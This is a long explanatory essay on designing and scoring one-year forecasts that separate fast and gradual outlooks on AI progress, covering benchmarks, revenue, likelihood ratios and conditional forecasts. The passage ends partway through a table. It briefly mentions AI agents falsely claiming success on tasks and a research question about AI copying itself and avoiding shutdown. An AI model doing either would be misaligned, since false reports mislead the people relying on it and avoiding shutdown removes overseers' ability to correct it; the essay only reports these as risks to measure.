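# Forecasting the next twelve months of frontier AI deployment: how to make and score contrasting short-horizon predictions

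## What a one-year AI forecast is, and the two outlooks compared here

A one-year AI forecast is a written prediction about artificial intelligence, with a number attached, that someone checks against events about twelve months later. These forecasts usually cover the test scores of AI systems, the revenue of the companies that build them, and how much people and businesses use them. Much of the interest in them comes from a dispute about the long run. The fast outlook is that AI will automate AI research, probably within about a decade, and that very rapid change will follow. The gradual outlook is that AI's effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Nobody can settle that dispute this year, but each outlook has some bearing on what to expect over the next twelve months, and anyone can check those expectations against what happens.

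### One question, from survey to answer

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, opened on 30 November 2024. The organizers asked the 421 respondents to predict, among other things, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as publicly reported by 31 December 2025.

A forecasting question is a statement about the future with a closing date and a rule that decides the answer. For the revenue question, the rule defined annualized revenue as one month's revenue times twelve. The organizers left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because it is hard to say which part of a large technology company's sales counts as AI revenue. They used the three largest AI-only companies by valuation instead, and kept that list fixed, though they acknowledged that another lab might overtake them.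 Respondents saw the latest figures the organizers had: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, about $1 billion projected for Anthropic by the end of that year, and $100 million for xAI in November. These add up to a baseline of $4.7 billion, though the OpenAI figure, the largest of the three, was already months old.

The closing date is the last day forecasters can enter or change a forecast, here 20 January 2025. It matters because later forecasts can use more news. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. Before the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The forecasting site Metaculus also hosted the revenue question, as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic,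 and xAI's publicly reported...* (2024), and kept it open until 31 December 2025. An estimate taken from that version in its last weeks reflected most of a year's news, so it is not a year-ahead forecast.

Respondents to the survey gave a best estimate and could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* counts 317 answers to the revenue question, 111 of them with a valid interval. The median estimate was $16 billion, but a median alone doesn't show how unsure people were. A second copy of the question, Metaculus' *What will be the sum...* (2025), which closed on 17 February 2025, gives more information about uncertainty, though only nine people forecast on it. Their combined median was $18.2 billion, with a quarter of the probability below $13.8 billion and a quarter above $26.2 billion.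 This 50% interval extends nearly twice as far above the median as below it, which is sensible for a quantity that grows by multiplication.

Resolution is the decision, after the event, on what the answer to a question was. Resolving the revenue question became harder when xAI acquired X, the social network, after the organizers had written the question, because X brought in revenue unrelated to AI models. In May 2025 the organizers announced that they would estimate xAI's AI-related revenue and count only that. When a question has no fair answer, organizers can annul it, which means they withdraw it without scoring it. They annulled another question in the same survey, on whether OpenAI would rate a model as high risk for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rating scheme in April 2025. They kept the revenue question, and its answer is most informative when read with the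 survey's other results.

### The measures that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so people can no longer use it to tell which of them is better.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, as a METR employee explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and the stricter 80% horizon requires 80% success. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only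 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It can keep rising after some of those benchmarks saturate, but Epoch sets the scale and may revise it. Under the rules of one Manifold prediction market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who resolves the market may convert them or call the result ambiguous.

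A growing firm's annualized revenue is higher than its revenue over the past year. Suppose monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $100 million in January to $210 million in December. The firm's revenue for the year is $1.86 billion, but its annualized revenue in December is $2.52 billion, twelve times that month's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than that. Their combined annualized revenue rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

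The share of firms using AI is the percentage of businesses that report using it in surveys. The figure depends on the wording of the question, and a firm where one department tries a chatbot may count the same as a firm that has reorganized its work around AI. Counts of individual users have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI use at nearly 53% of the population within three years, but that figure doesn't distinguish people who use it hourly from people who use it twice a year.

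### Capability, deployment and adoption

Capability is what a system can do, and benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI all measure it. Deployment is what a company releases, and to whom. Adoption is who uses the release and with what effect. The share of firms using AI measures adoption. Revenue measures it roughly, since a sale shows only that the buyer thought the product was worth paying for.

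An AI capability can exist, and even be deployed, long before many people adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold the gradual outlook, report in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, on ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered these models, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. Their 2025 essay of the same name, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so seldom that it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

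The essay uses a finer, four-part division throughout. Invention is developing new AI methods, and innovation is developing products from them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, while diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, sometimes with changes to organizations and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan traces one case through these stages, from large language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals making simple apps with AI, and finally to extremely personalized software.

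### The fast outlook: AI that speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the fast outlook. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting program. *AI 2027* predicts a feedback loop in which an AI company uses its models to do AI research, the research produces better models, and those models speed up the research further.

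They track the loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. They estimate that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and added computing power for the rest, so on simple arithmetic a multiplier of 1.5 raises the total pace by about a quarter. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and each additional coder adds less. They expect those parts, including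 "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), to stop being bottlenecks, but they also accept that physical limits would eventually end the process.

The AI 2027 scenario is hard to dismiss because it depends little on change outside the AI company. OpenBrain withholds its second-generation model from the public and uses it for research, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not hold back the feedback loop. AI 2027 also cites METR's finding that AI's time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 on. It estimates that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

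The weak step in the argument is the one from coding to research as a whole. On the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Lifland himself presented the claim that a superhuman coder would significantly raise research productivity as a hypothesis. By August 2026 the group gave the most weight in its own forecasts to "uplift", the degree to which AI speeds up coding work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

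### The gradual outlook: use sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie outside the laboratory. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that developers learn what is wrong with a product from the people who use it, so they can't learn faster than people use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a game-playing system that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken about twenty years to develop because each stage has to be proven on real roads.

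The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had been relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. Even when a product works, its effect depends on people adapting to it. Electric dynamos had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around electricity.

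Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that readers who came to agree with them after a disappointing model release had misunderstood the argument. They do not think self-improving AI research would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems and better technical design cannot remove them. But they say they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement arrives.

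The disagreement is then largely about what an AI company can learn from work done inside the company. AlphaZero supports the fast outlook for tasks with quick, exact feedback, which include parts of software engineering. Driving and medicine support the gradual outlook. AI research probably falls in between, since a program can check a piece of code in seconds while a large training experiment takes far longer. Neither side has shown that its examples are representative.

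### A dated scenario against a median outcome

The two texts also differ in kind, which makes it awkward to draw forecasts from them. *AI 2027* has dates and figures. For 2026 it has OpenBrain reaching $35 billion in annual revenue, the stock market rising 30% and, late in the year, 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington. Yet *AI 2027* never claimed that its whole story was more likely than not. The team's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well, was 2027. Their medians at publication were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen, according to the two groups' joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more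 likely to come true, but detail gives people specific hypotheses to work with.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. When the other side asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They think writing scenarios makes sense only to people who already hold the fast outlook. A missed date in *AI 2027* does not refute the fast outlook, and "like 2025" is too loose to grade, so someone has to turn both outlooks into questions that can be scored.

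### Why forecast one year ahead

After twelve months, a forecaster still remembers the reasoning behind a forecast and can improve it next time. AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, found it useful to register forecasts for 2025 and compare them with events, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It then helped run a second survey, whose questions resolve on 31 December 2026. Sometimes an error shows before the year ends. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a METR employee who made predictions for 2026 in mid-January reports that by early March the prediction for the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

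A year is also short enough for existing trends to be useful. *AI 2027* calls its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, because it mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, it predicts that AI-driven research will push progress above those trends. But over a single year, people with either outlook may extrapolate the same trends, and the two groups of authors did find that they agreed on a good deal about the next few years. A question that both sides would answer the same way doesn't help choose between the outlooks.

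Forecasters therefore start by choosing questions on which the outlooks differ. They write each question clearly enough that a stranger could determine the answer, then estimate the answer each outlook implies. When the year is over, they score the estimates and then interpret the results.

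## Finding questions on which the two outlooks disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on using AI to do AI research. The attendees included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote AI as Normal Technology, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The three looked for points about the near future on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but were surprised to find none. They describe this in a note to their joint essay, which Asterisk published that November.

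Carlini drafted the essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views. All of them thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably do a simple errand such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. By "reliably" they meant without occasional spectacular failures, such as booking nothing but claiming success.

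They expected that AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland only barely agreed, since their medians by then were 2033, 2030 and 2035, respectively. Until AGI arrives, both groups expect AI to behave much like other technologies and to speed up AI research only moderately.

A one-year forecast made in 2025 or 2026 therefore ends before the two accounts clearly diverge, so the forecaster has to work with smaller differences.

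### How the same evidence fits both outlooks

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report a further difficulty from the same workshop. They concluded that new data on the automation of AI research may not settle the dispute even when it arrives, because people read the data through different assumptions. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while humans are still better in some important areas. The two clusters kept talking past each other, and Toner and colleagues traced this to four different pictures of how automation proceeds:

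- **Explosion.** AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. As it takes over more of the work, the gain grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each bottleneck gives way soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work here too, but each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** This rule from computer science concerns the limit that the slow parts of a process place on the whole. AI writes code and runs experiments, but it cannot devise new research programs or operate data centers, so those tasks set the pace.
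- **Expanding pie.** Researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

A year of data may not distinguish the two outlooks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI makes 30% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 73, so research runs about 1.4 times as fast. If AI later speeds up 70% of the work by the same factor, research runs 2.7 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup can never pass 3.3 times, even if AI does that 70% instantly, because the other 30% still takes 30 days. Under the explosion outlook, AI soon takes over the other 30% as well. Someone who holds either outlook would expect a measurement of 1.4 this year.

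Toner and colleagues give examples of how each cluster can explain evidence that seems to count against it. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that leading models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only lack good software for it and will catch up quickly once they have it. Conversely, someone who expects fast progress may see acceleration in the growing share of tasks that are automated, while someone who expects slow progress can answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

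Both outlooks can also explain findings from 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models. Someone with the fast outlook can count this as the early part of the predicted curve. Someone with the gradual outlook can reply that one new kind of model produced a jump, which is different from AI speeding up its own development.

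Another example is Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which covers very large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be a decent amount faster. However, the slower cluster at the workshop regards easily checked tasks as unrepresentative, and the author also thinks AI can complete only much shorter tasks with 90% reliability.

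None of these replies is unreasonable, but people can make them after the result is known, when they risk nothing by doing so. Someone who has to state a probability beforehand can still explain away a surprise, but the probability stays on record. Stating it in advance also lets a forecaster calculate, before the year begins, how much they are likely to learn from a question.

### Measuring how well a question separates two outlooks

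For a yes-or-no question, the likelihood ratio is the probability the first outlook gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave to it. If the first outlook implies an 80% chance of "yes" and the second implies 40%, then a "yes" gives a ratio of 80/40, or 2 to 1 in favor of the first. A "no" gives 20/60, or 3 to 1 in favor of the second.

By Bayes' rule, an onlooker's odds after the answer equal their odds before it times the likelihood ratio. An onlooker who began at even odds between the outlooks would move to 2 to 1 for the first after a "yes", which is a 67% chance that it is right. After a "no", they would give the first outlook a 25% chance.

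When choosing questions, nobody knows the answer yet, so the forecaster needs an average over the possible answers. The usual choice is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the first outlook gives probability p to "yes" and the second gives q, then, supposing the first outlook is right, the expected value is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For 80% against 40%, the sum is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or 0.335 nats. For 60% against 50%, it is 0.020 nats. Reducing the gap between the probabilities from 40 points to 10 here cuts the expected evidence by a factor of about seventeen.

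| First outlook | Second outlook | Ratio if "yes" | Ratio if "no" | Expected nats if the first is right | Expected nats if the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.335 | 0.382 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0.95 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

The last row is the sort of dramatic event people often propose when asked what would change their minds. If it happened, it would favor the first outlook ten to one. But even people with the first outlook give it only a 5% chance this year, so an onlooker would learn almost nothing from its absence. The question may still be worth including as an alarm, but it is a poor choice for learning within a year which outlook is right.

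Logarithms also make it easier to combine a whole year's results, because evidence from independent questions can be added. But the calculation assumes that 80% and 40% are the probabilities people with each outlook would actually give, and for benchmark scores the actual probabilities are often much closer together than an outsider would guess.

### Why benchmark scores often separate badly

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others. But Epoch AI points out in its review of the survey that someone can expect a later date without expecting lower scores, if they think benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how far AI still has to go.

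Its example is the disagreement between Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Two people in their position can expect models to get similar scores next December and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much a given score means. If one of them put 75% on a model passing some threshold and the other put 70%, the answer would provide an expected 0.006 nats of evidence. It would take more than fifty such independent questions to match a single question on which one put 80% and the other 40%.

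The graded survey gives some support to this. On the benchmarks related to AI research, respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059, where higher is better. A difference this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time between equally good groups. So the two groups predicted a year of benchmark results about equally well, despite disagreeing about when AI would surpass human workers. The respondents mostly came through AI Digest's own newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected such AI by 2030, so the survey included few people as far from the fast outlook as Erdil.

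The same disagreement appears in the joint essay in Asterisk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score doesn't show the ability people take it to show. In their view, an AI system with superhuman scores on SWE-bench might still be unable to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but think it is smaller. They treat RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and HCAST, a set of software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. A saturated benchmark is therefore compatible with both positions, and a forecaster can only learn about the size of the gap by asking what happens after AI systems reach high scores.

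### Asking about use, output and research speed

A high benchmark score might lead people to use a model for serious work. They might then get more done, and if the work is AI research, it might speed up. Questions about these later steps should separate the outlooks better than questions about scores, because each step depends on things the outlooks dispute. For example, two people who expect the same SWE-bench score may have quite different expectations about how often an engineer will have to correct the model's code.

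Toner and colleagues list indicators that bear on this chain. Some are still tests of capability, but they cover weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss: whether AI can finish tasks that take people months, handle "messy" tasks with vague goals and hard-to-measure success, and retain new facts and skills as it works. They found few existing measures of these abilities apart from METR's time horizon. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to test AI on long, messy tasks in real settings.

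The next candidates are benchmarks of AI research itself, which Toner and colleagues arrange as a ladder. Software and hardware engineering is at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, with strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. How quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next may be informative, but they warn that the top may show little progress until shortly before full automation. This is a serious limit for a one-year forecaster, because the gradual outlook implies a year of little progress on the upper rungs, and the fast outlook also allows one at any time except in the last few years before full automation.

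The remaining indicators come from inside AI companies: the size of the tasks that researchers hand over to AI, how often a person has to step in, how the company divides its spending between staff and computing power, and the delay between using a model internally and releasing it. The workshop's organizers marked measurements of the pace of AI research and researchers' own impressions as both valuable and feasible to collect now. This evidence reflects real work, but companies choose what to publish and may prefer figures that attract investors. Some of it also arrives late. If AI took over research quickly, it could sideline people before hiring and firing patterns changed.

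Despite these problems, research speed does seem to have lagged behind the easier measures. A passage quoted in the comments at Second Thoughts gives the AI 2027 team's own estimates for 2026. AI's speed-up of research was 17% of what they had predicted for that point. Their overall figure, which mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction, was 65%, and revenue was 80%. Someone who asked only about benchmarks or revenue would have missed the measure that was furthest behind the prediction, which is also the one the scenario's argument depends on most. The 17% estimate is rough because outsiders can't observe research speed directly.

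Some participants at the CSET workshop found it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things too, while others expected it to need costly data from each new field. Toner and colleagues connect this disagreement to sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and to serial experimentation, the need in many fields to see the result of one trial before designing the next. A forecaster could ask whether new models need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job. The answer would bear on the claim that real-world use sets the pace, and could come before AI has transformed an industry. Forecasters can also examine this claim through customers' behavior, using questions about adoption and revenue.

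### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, which helps show where two people disagree. If their forecasts still differ when both assume that AI can do month-long research projects, they disagree about what follows from that ability. If their forecasts no longer differ, they probably disagreed about whether AI would have the ability.

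In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a pilot of this approach. They questioned eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions or on a public platform. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. Specifically, they asked for the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

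Effective compute combines progress in computing power and in algorithms. Its growth from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute rose fourfold. Models from different years are hard to compare on any single benchmark, so the definition relied on an imagined panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

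The experts gave the threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. The organizers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. If the experts were right, the answer to the main question would favor their forecast over the superforecasters' by an expected 0.071 nats without the supposition and 0.002 with it. Asking them to suppose that AI had succeeded on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, had little effect on either group, since many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

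METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is fair if AI succeeds, but a failure may not resolve it. The experts' median forecast hardly moved when they supposed success. A single expert whose two forecasts matched those medians, and who thought success as likely as not, would still be at 19.5% after a failure. A superforecaster who went from 8% to 18% on success, and who gave success a 30% chance, would fall to about 4% after a failure, so the gap between the two would widen. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic, and an expert who had thought success nearly certain would drop further, but the example shows why an organizer should ask for forecasts conditional on both success and failure.

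The pilot also asked about four extreme events in society, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their probabilities a good deal when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration in AI research, but here the gap remained. The written explanations suggest that the groups disagreed about what the acceleration would lead to. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and AGI to imply a huge change in energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use so much because of physical barriers and human intervention. This disagreement is close to the dispute between the two outlooks.

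With only eighteen participants, these numbers are no more than suggestive. On several questions the participants' answers differed by a factor of about a thousand, which makes the medians fragile. Some participants also seem to have understood the definitions differently, although the definitions were carefully written. The experts all had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and METR says they do not represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters were not chosen to represent the gradual outlook. The question also runs to 2029, so the pilot shows how to find a useful question but does not provide one that can be settled within a year.

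The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier paper *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that the answer to even a good question may narrow a disagreement only slightly. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics searched together for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, by 2100. By the end, the worried group's median probability was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the organizers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

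FRI rates questions by their "value of information", which is how far a person expects the answer to move their own belief, and their "value of discrimination", which is how far the answer would bring two people together. Both measures depend on what people say they would conclude from the answer, whereas the likelihood ratio compares fixed predictions. A question can therefore do well on the likelihood ratio and badly on FRI's measures if people have a ready explanation for either answer, as many at the CSET workshop did.

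FRI also found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. But its participants were arguing about extinction, and a person can expect an AI boom without expecting extinction. The two outlooks compared here differ about the pace of economic and scientific change itself, so economic questions about use and output should be more informative for them. A later FRI project offers a little support. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about events that would shift their view of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Among those resolving by 2030, the questions from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the better interview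 questions, about revenue from deep learning, scored 1.68% of the maximum possible value, against 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

The method took a lot of work, and eight judges are again very few. Still, it suggests that an organizer who wants to separate two outlooks should start by asking people what would change their minds, and be wary of choosing platform questions by how many people have answered them.

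### Letting each side state its own probabilities

The remaining danger is that an analyst invents the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their outlook, so an analyst may guess them. Suppose the analyst assigns a question 80% under the fast outlook and 40% under the gradual one, for an expected 0.335 nats of evidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor would in fact have said 75%, the true figure is 0.007 nats, and almost all the expected evidence came from the wrong guess. An analyst who favors the fast outlook could then score a "yes" as a defeat for the gradual one, even though its holders had also expected "yes".

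The remedy is to have people from each side write down or approve their own numbers before the closing date. This might also uncover disagreements that don't show in the joint essay. Its signatories agreed that benchmarks could "possibly" saturate by 2027 or 2028, but one person might use that word for a 30% chance and another for 90%. If the two groups were that far apart and the higher number was right, the answer would carry an expected 0.79 nats, more than twice as much as the 80% against 40% question. They may well be closer than that, but no one can tell from the wording. The workshop searched for strongly held disagreements, so it may have missed moderate ones.

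It would help to ask each side for three more numbers: its guess at the other side's probability, its probability for some later event if the question resolves "yes", and its probability for that event if the question resolves "no". The first shows whether the two sides understand each other, which FRI's participants mostly did by the end of their eight weeks. The other two commit each side to an interpretation of the result. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related exercise in which one person borrows the structure of another's argument and fills in their own probabilities. Two people who do this can see which step they disagree about, even if neither would have chosen that structure.

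An organizer can then ask respondents again once the answer is known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this with a trial of whether AI chatbots help people with laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. The chatbots helped less than most respondents had expected. After learning this, most respondents lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but only slightly.

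## Writing capability questions that can be settled

Two forecasters can write down their probabilities and still disagree about the result at the end of the year because they had different events in mind. "AI will outperform programmers by next December" could refer to a test score, a controlled trial or the impressions of people who hire programmers. The question writer has to rule out all but one reading before anyone forecasts, while neither side knows which reading will favor it.

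### The parts of a question

The question "Will an AI system score 90% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, by the end of next year?" needs more detail before it can be settled. The writer should define the score exactly, for example as the percentage of tasks that a single model completes on its first attempt. The writer should also specify the version of the benchmark, since maintainers often revise their tests, and who must run it, because a company and an outside evaluator may get different scores. Finally, the writer should state which tools the model may use and how much the run may cost.

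The source is the page or report where someone will look up the answer. The cut-off needs a time zone, and the writer should specify whether the test or its publication has to happen by then, since a company may run a test in December and publish the result in January. The question also needs a rule for what happens if the source changes or disappears. The organizer might use a substitute source, ask a panel or annul the question.

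In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate how often questions need that last rule. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about the end of 2025, and an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of them by hand. Three had to be annulled because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures. The estimated annulment rate from this sample is about 4% (95% interval 1% to 8%), compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Most of the questions were about politics, economics and law. AI Digest's survey for 2025 lost one of its eleven questions, but eleven is too few to show whether AI questions need annulment more often.

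Bosse and colleagues also found it hard to confirm that something had not happened. If nobody reports a US attack on Greenland, there wasn't one, but journalists may not report an addition to a sanctions list. This is a problem for people who doubt that AI will progress quickly, because they often predict that something won't happen.

### One claim, rewritten until two opponents agree on it

The programmer Taylor Lunt listed such predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* to record his disagreement with AI 2027, which he thought was very inaccurate. One is that AI will not substantially speed up software development projects by the end of 2027. For example, he rejects a prediction he attributes to AI 2027, that people will make games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. An organizer might want to turn his claim into a one-year question that closes on 31 December 2026.

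The game is a poor place to start, even though anyone can check whether a game exists. The games of 2025 ranged from one-person puzzles to productions that took large teams several years, and hobbyists could make the simplest kind in a weekend without AI. The dates also don't match. If a studio made an impressive game in a month in September 2027, Lunt could point out that the July prediction had failed, and his opponent could answer that AI had plainly sped up a project.

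So the organizer goes back to the general claim and asks what "substantially" means. Lunt estimates that AI improves his own productivity by less than 25%, which is a possible threshold. He doesn't say that anything above 25% would be substantial, so the organizer has to ask him. Even if he agrees, the figure is ambiguous. If productivity means work done per hour, a 25% gain cuts a 100-hour project to 80 hours, but someone else may take it to mean a quarter less time, or 75 hours. If the project took 78 hours, each side could claim to have won. The organizer therefore defines the speedup as hours without AI divided by hours with AI, and sets the threshold at 1.25.

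The ratio also depends on which hours are counted. Suppose writing code takes 40 of the 100 hours, and AI halves that part. The project then takes 80 hours, and the ratio is exactly 1.25. If writing code took only 30 hours before AI, the project takes 85 and the ratio is 1.18, although coding is twice as fast in both cases. Lunt's claim is about projects, so the count should run until the client accepts the software and include the time developers spend checking and repairing what the AI wrote.

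"Hours without AI" is still hard to measure, because people do each project only once. A comparison with projects from 2024 would mislead if developers with better tools now take on harder work. A randomized trial avoids this problem by having researchers list the projects first and then randomly choose which ones developers may use AI for. The organizer should arrange the trial before the question opens, since otherwise there may be no way to resolve it. Both opponents should approve the researchers and the tools, because a trial of outdated AI would favor Lunt, and one with an unlimited budget might favor his opponent.

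Before the closing date, the organizer can invent some results and ask each opponent to resolve the question separately. One invented report might find that developers with AI finished 1.4 times as fast, but that clients never accepted a third of their projects. If one opponent answers "yes" and the other "no", the wording lacks a rule for unfinished projects. The organizer adds one and tries again until the answers match. The result might look like this:

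| Part | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Mean working hours per project without AI, divided by mean working hours with AI, from the start of work until the client accepts the software. A ratio of 1.25 or more means "yes", whatever the margin of error. A project that no client has accepted by the end of the trial counts as 320 hours in either group. |
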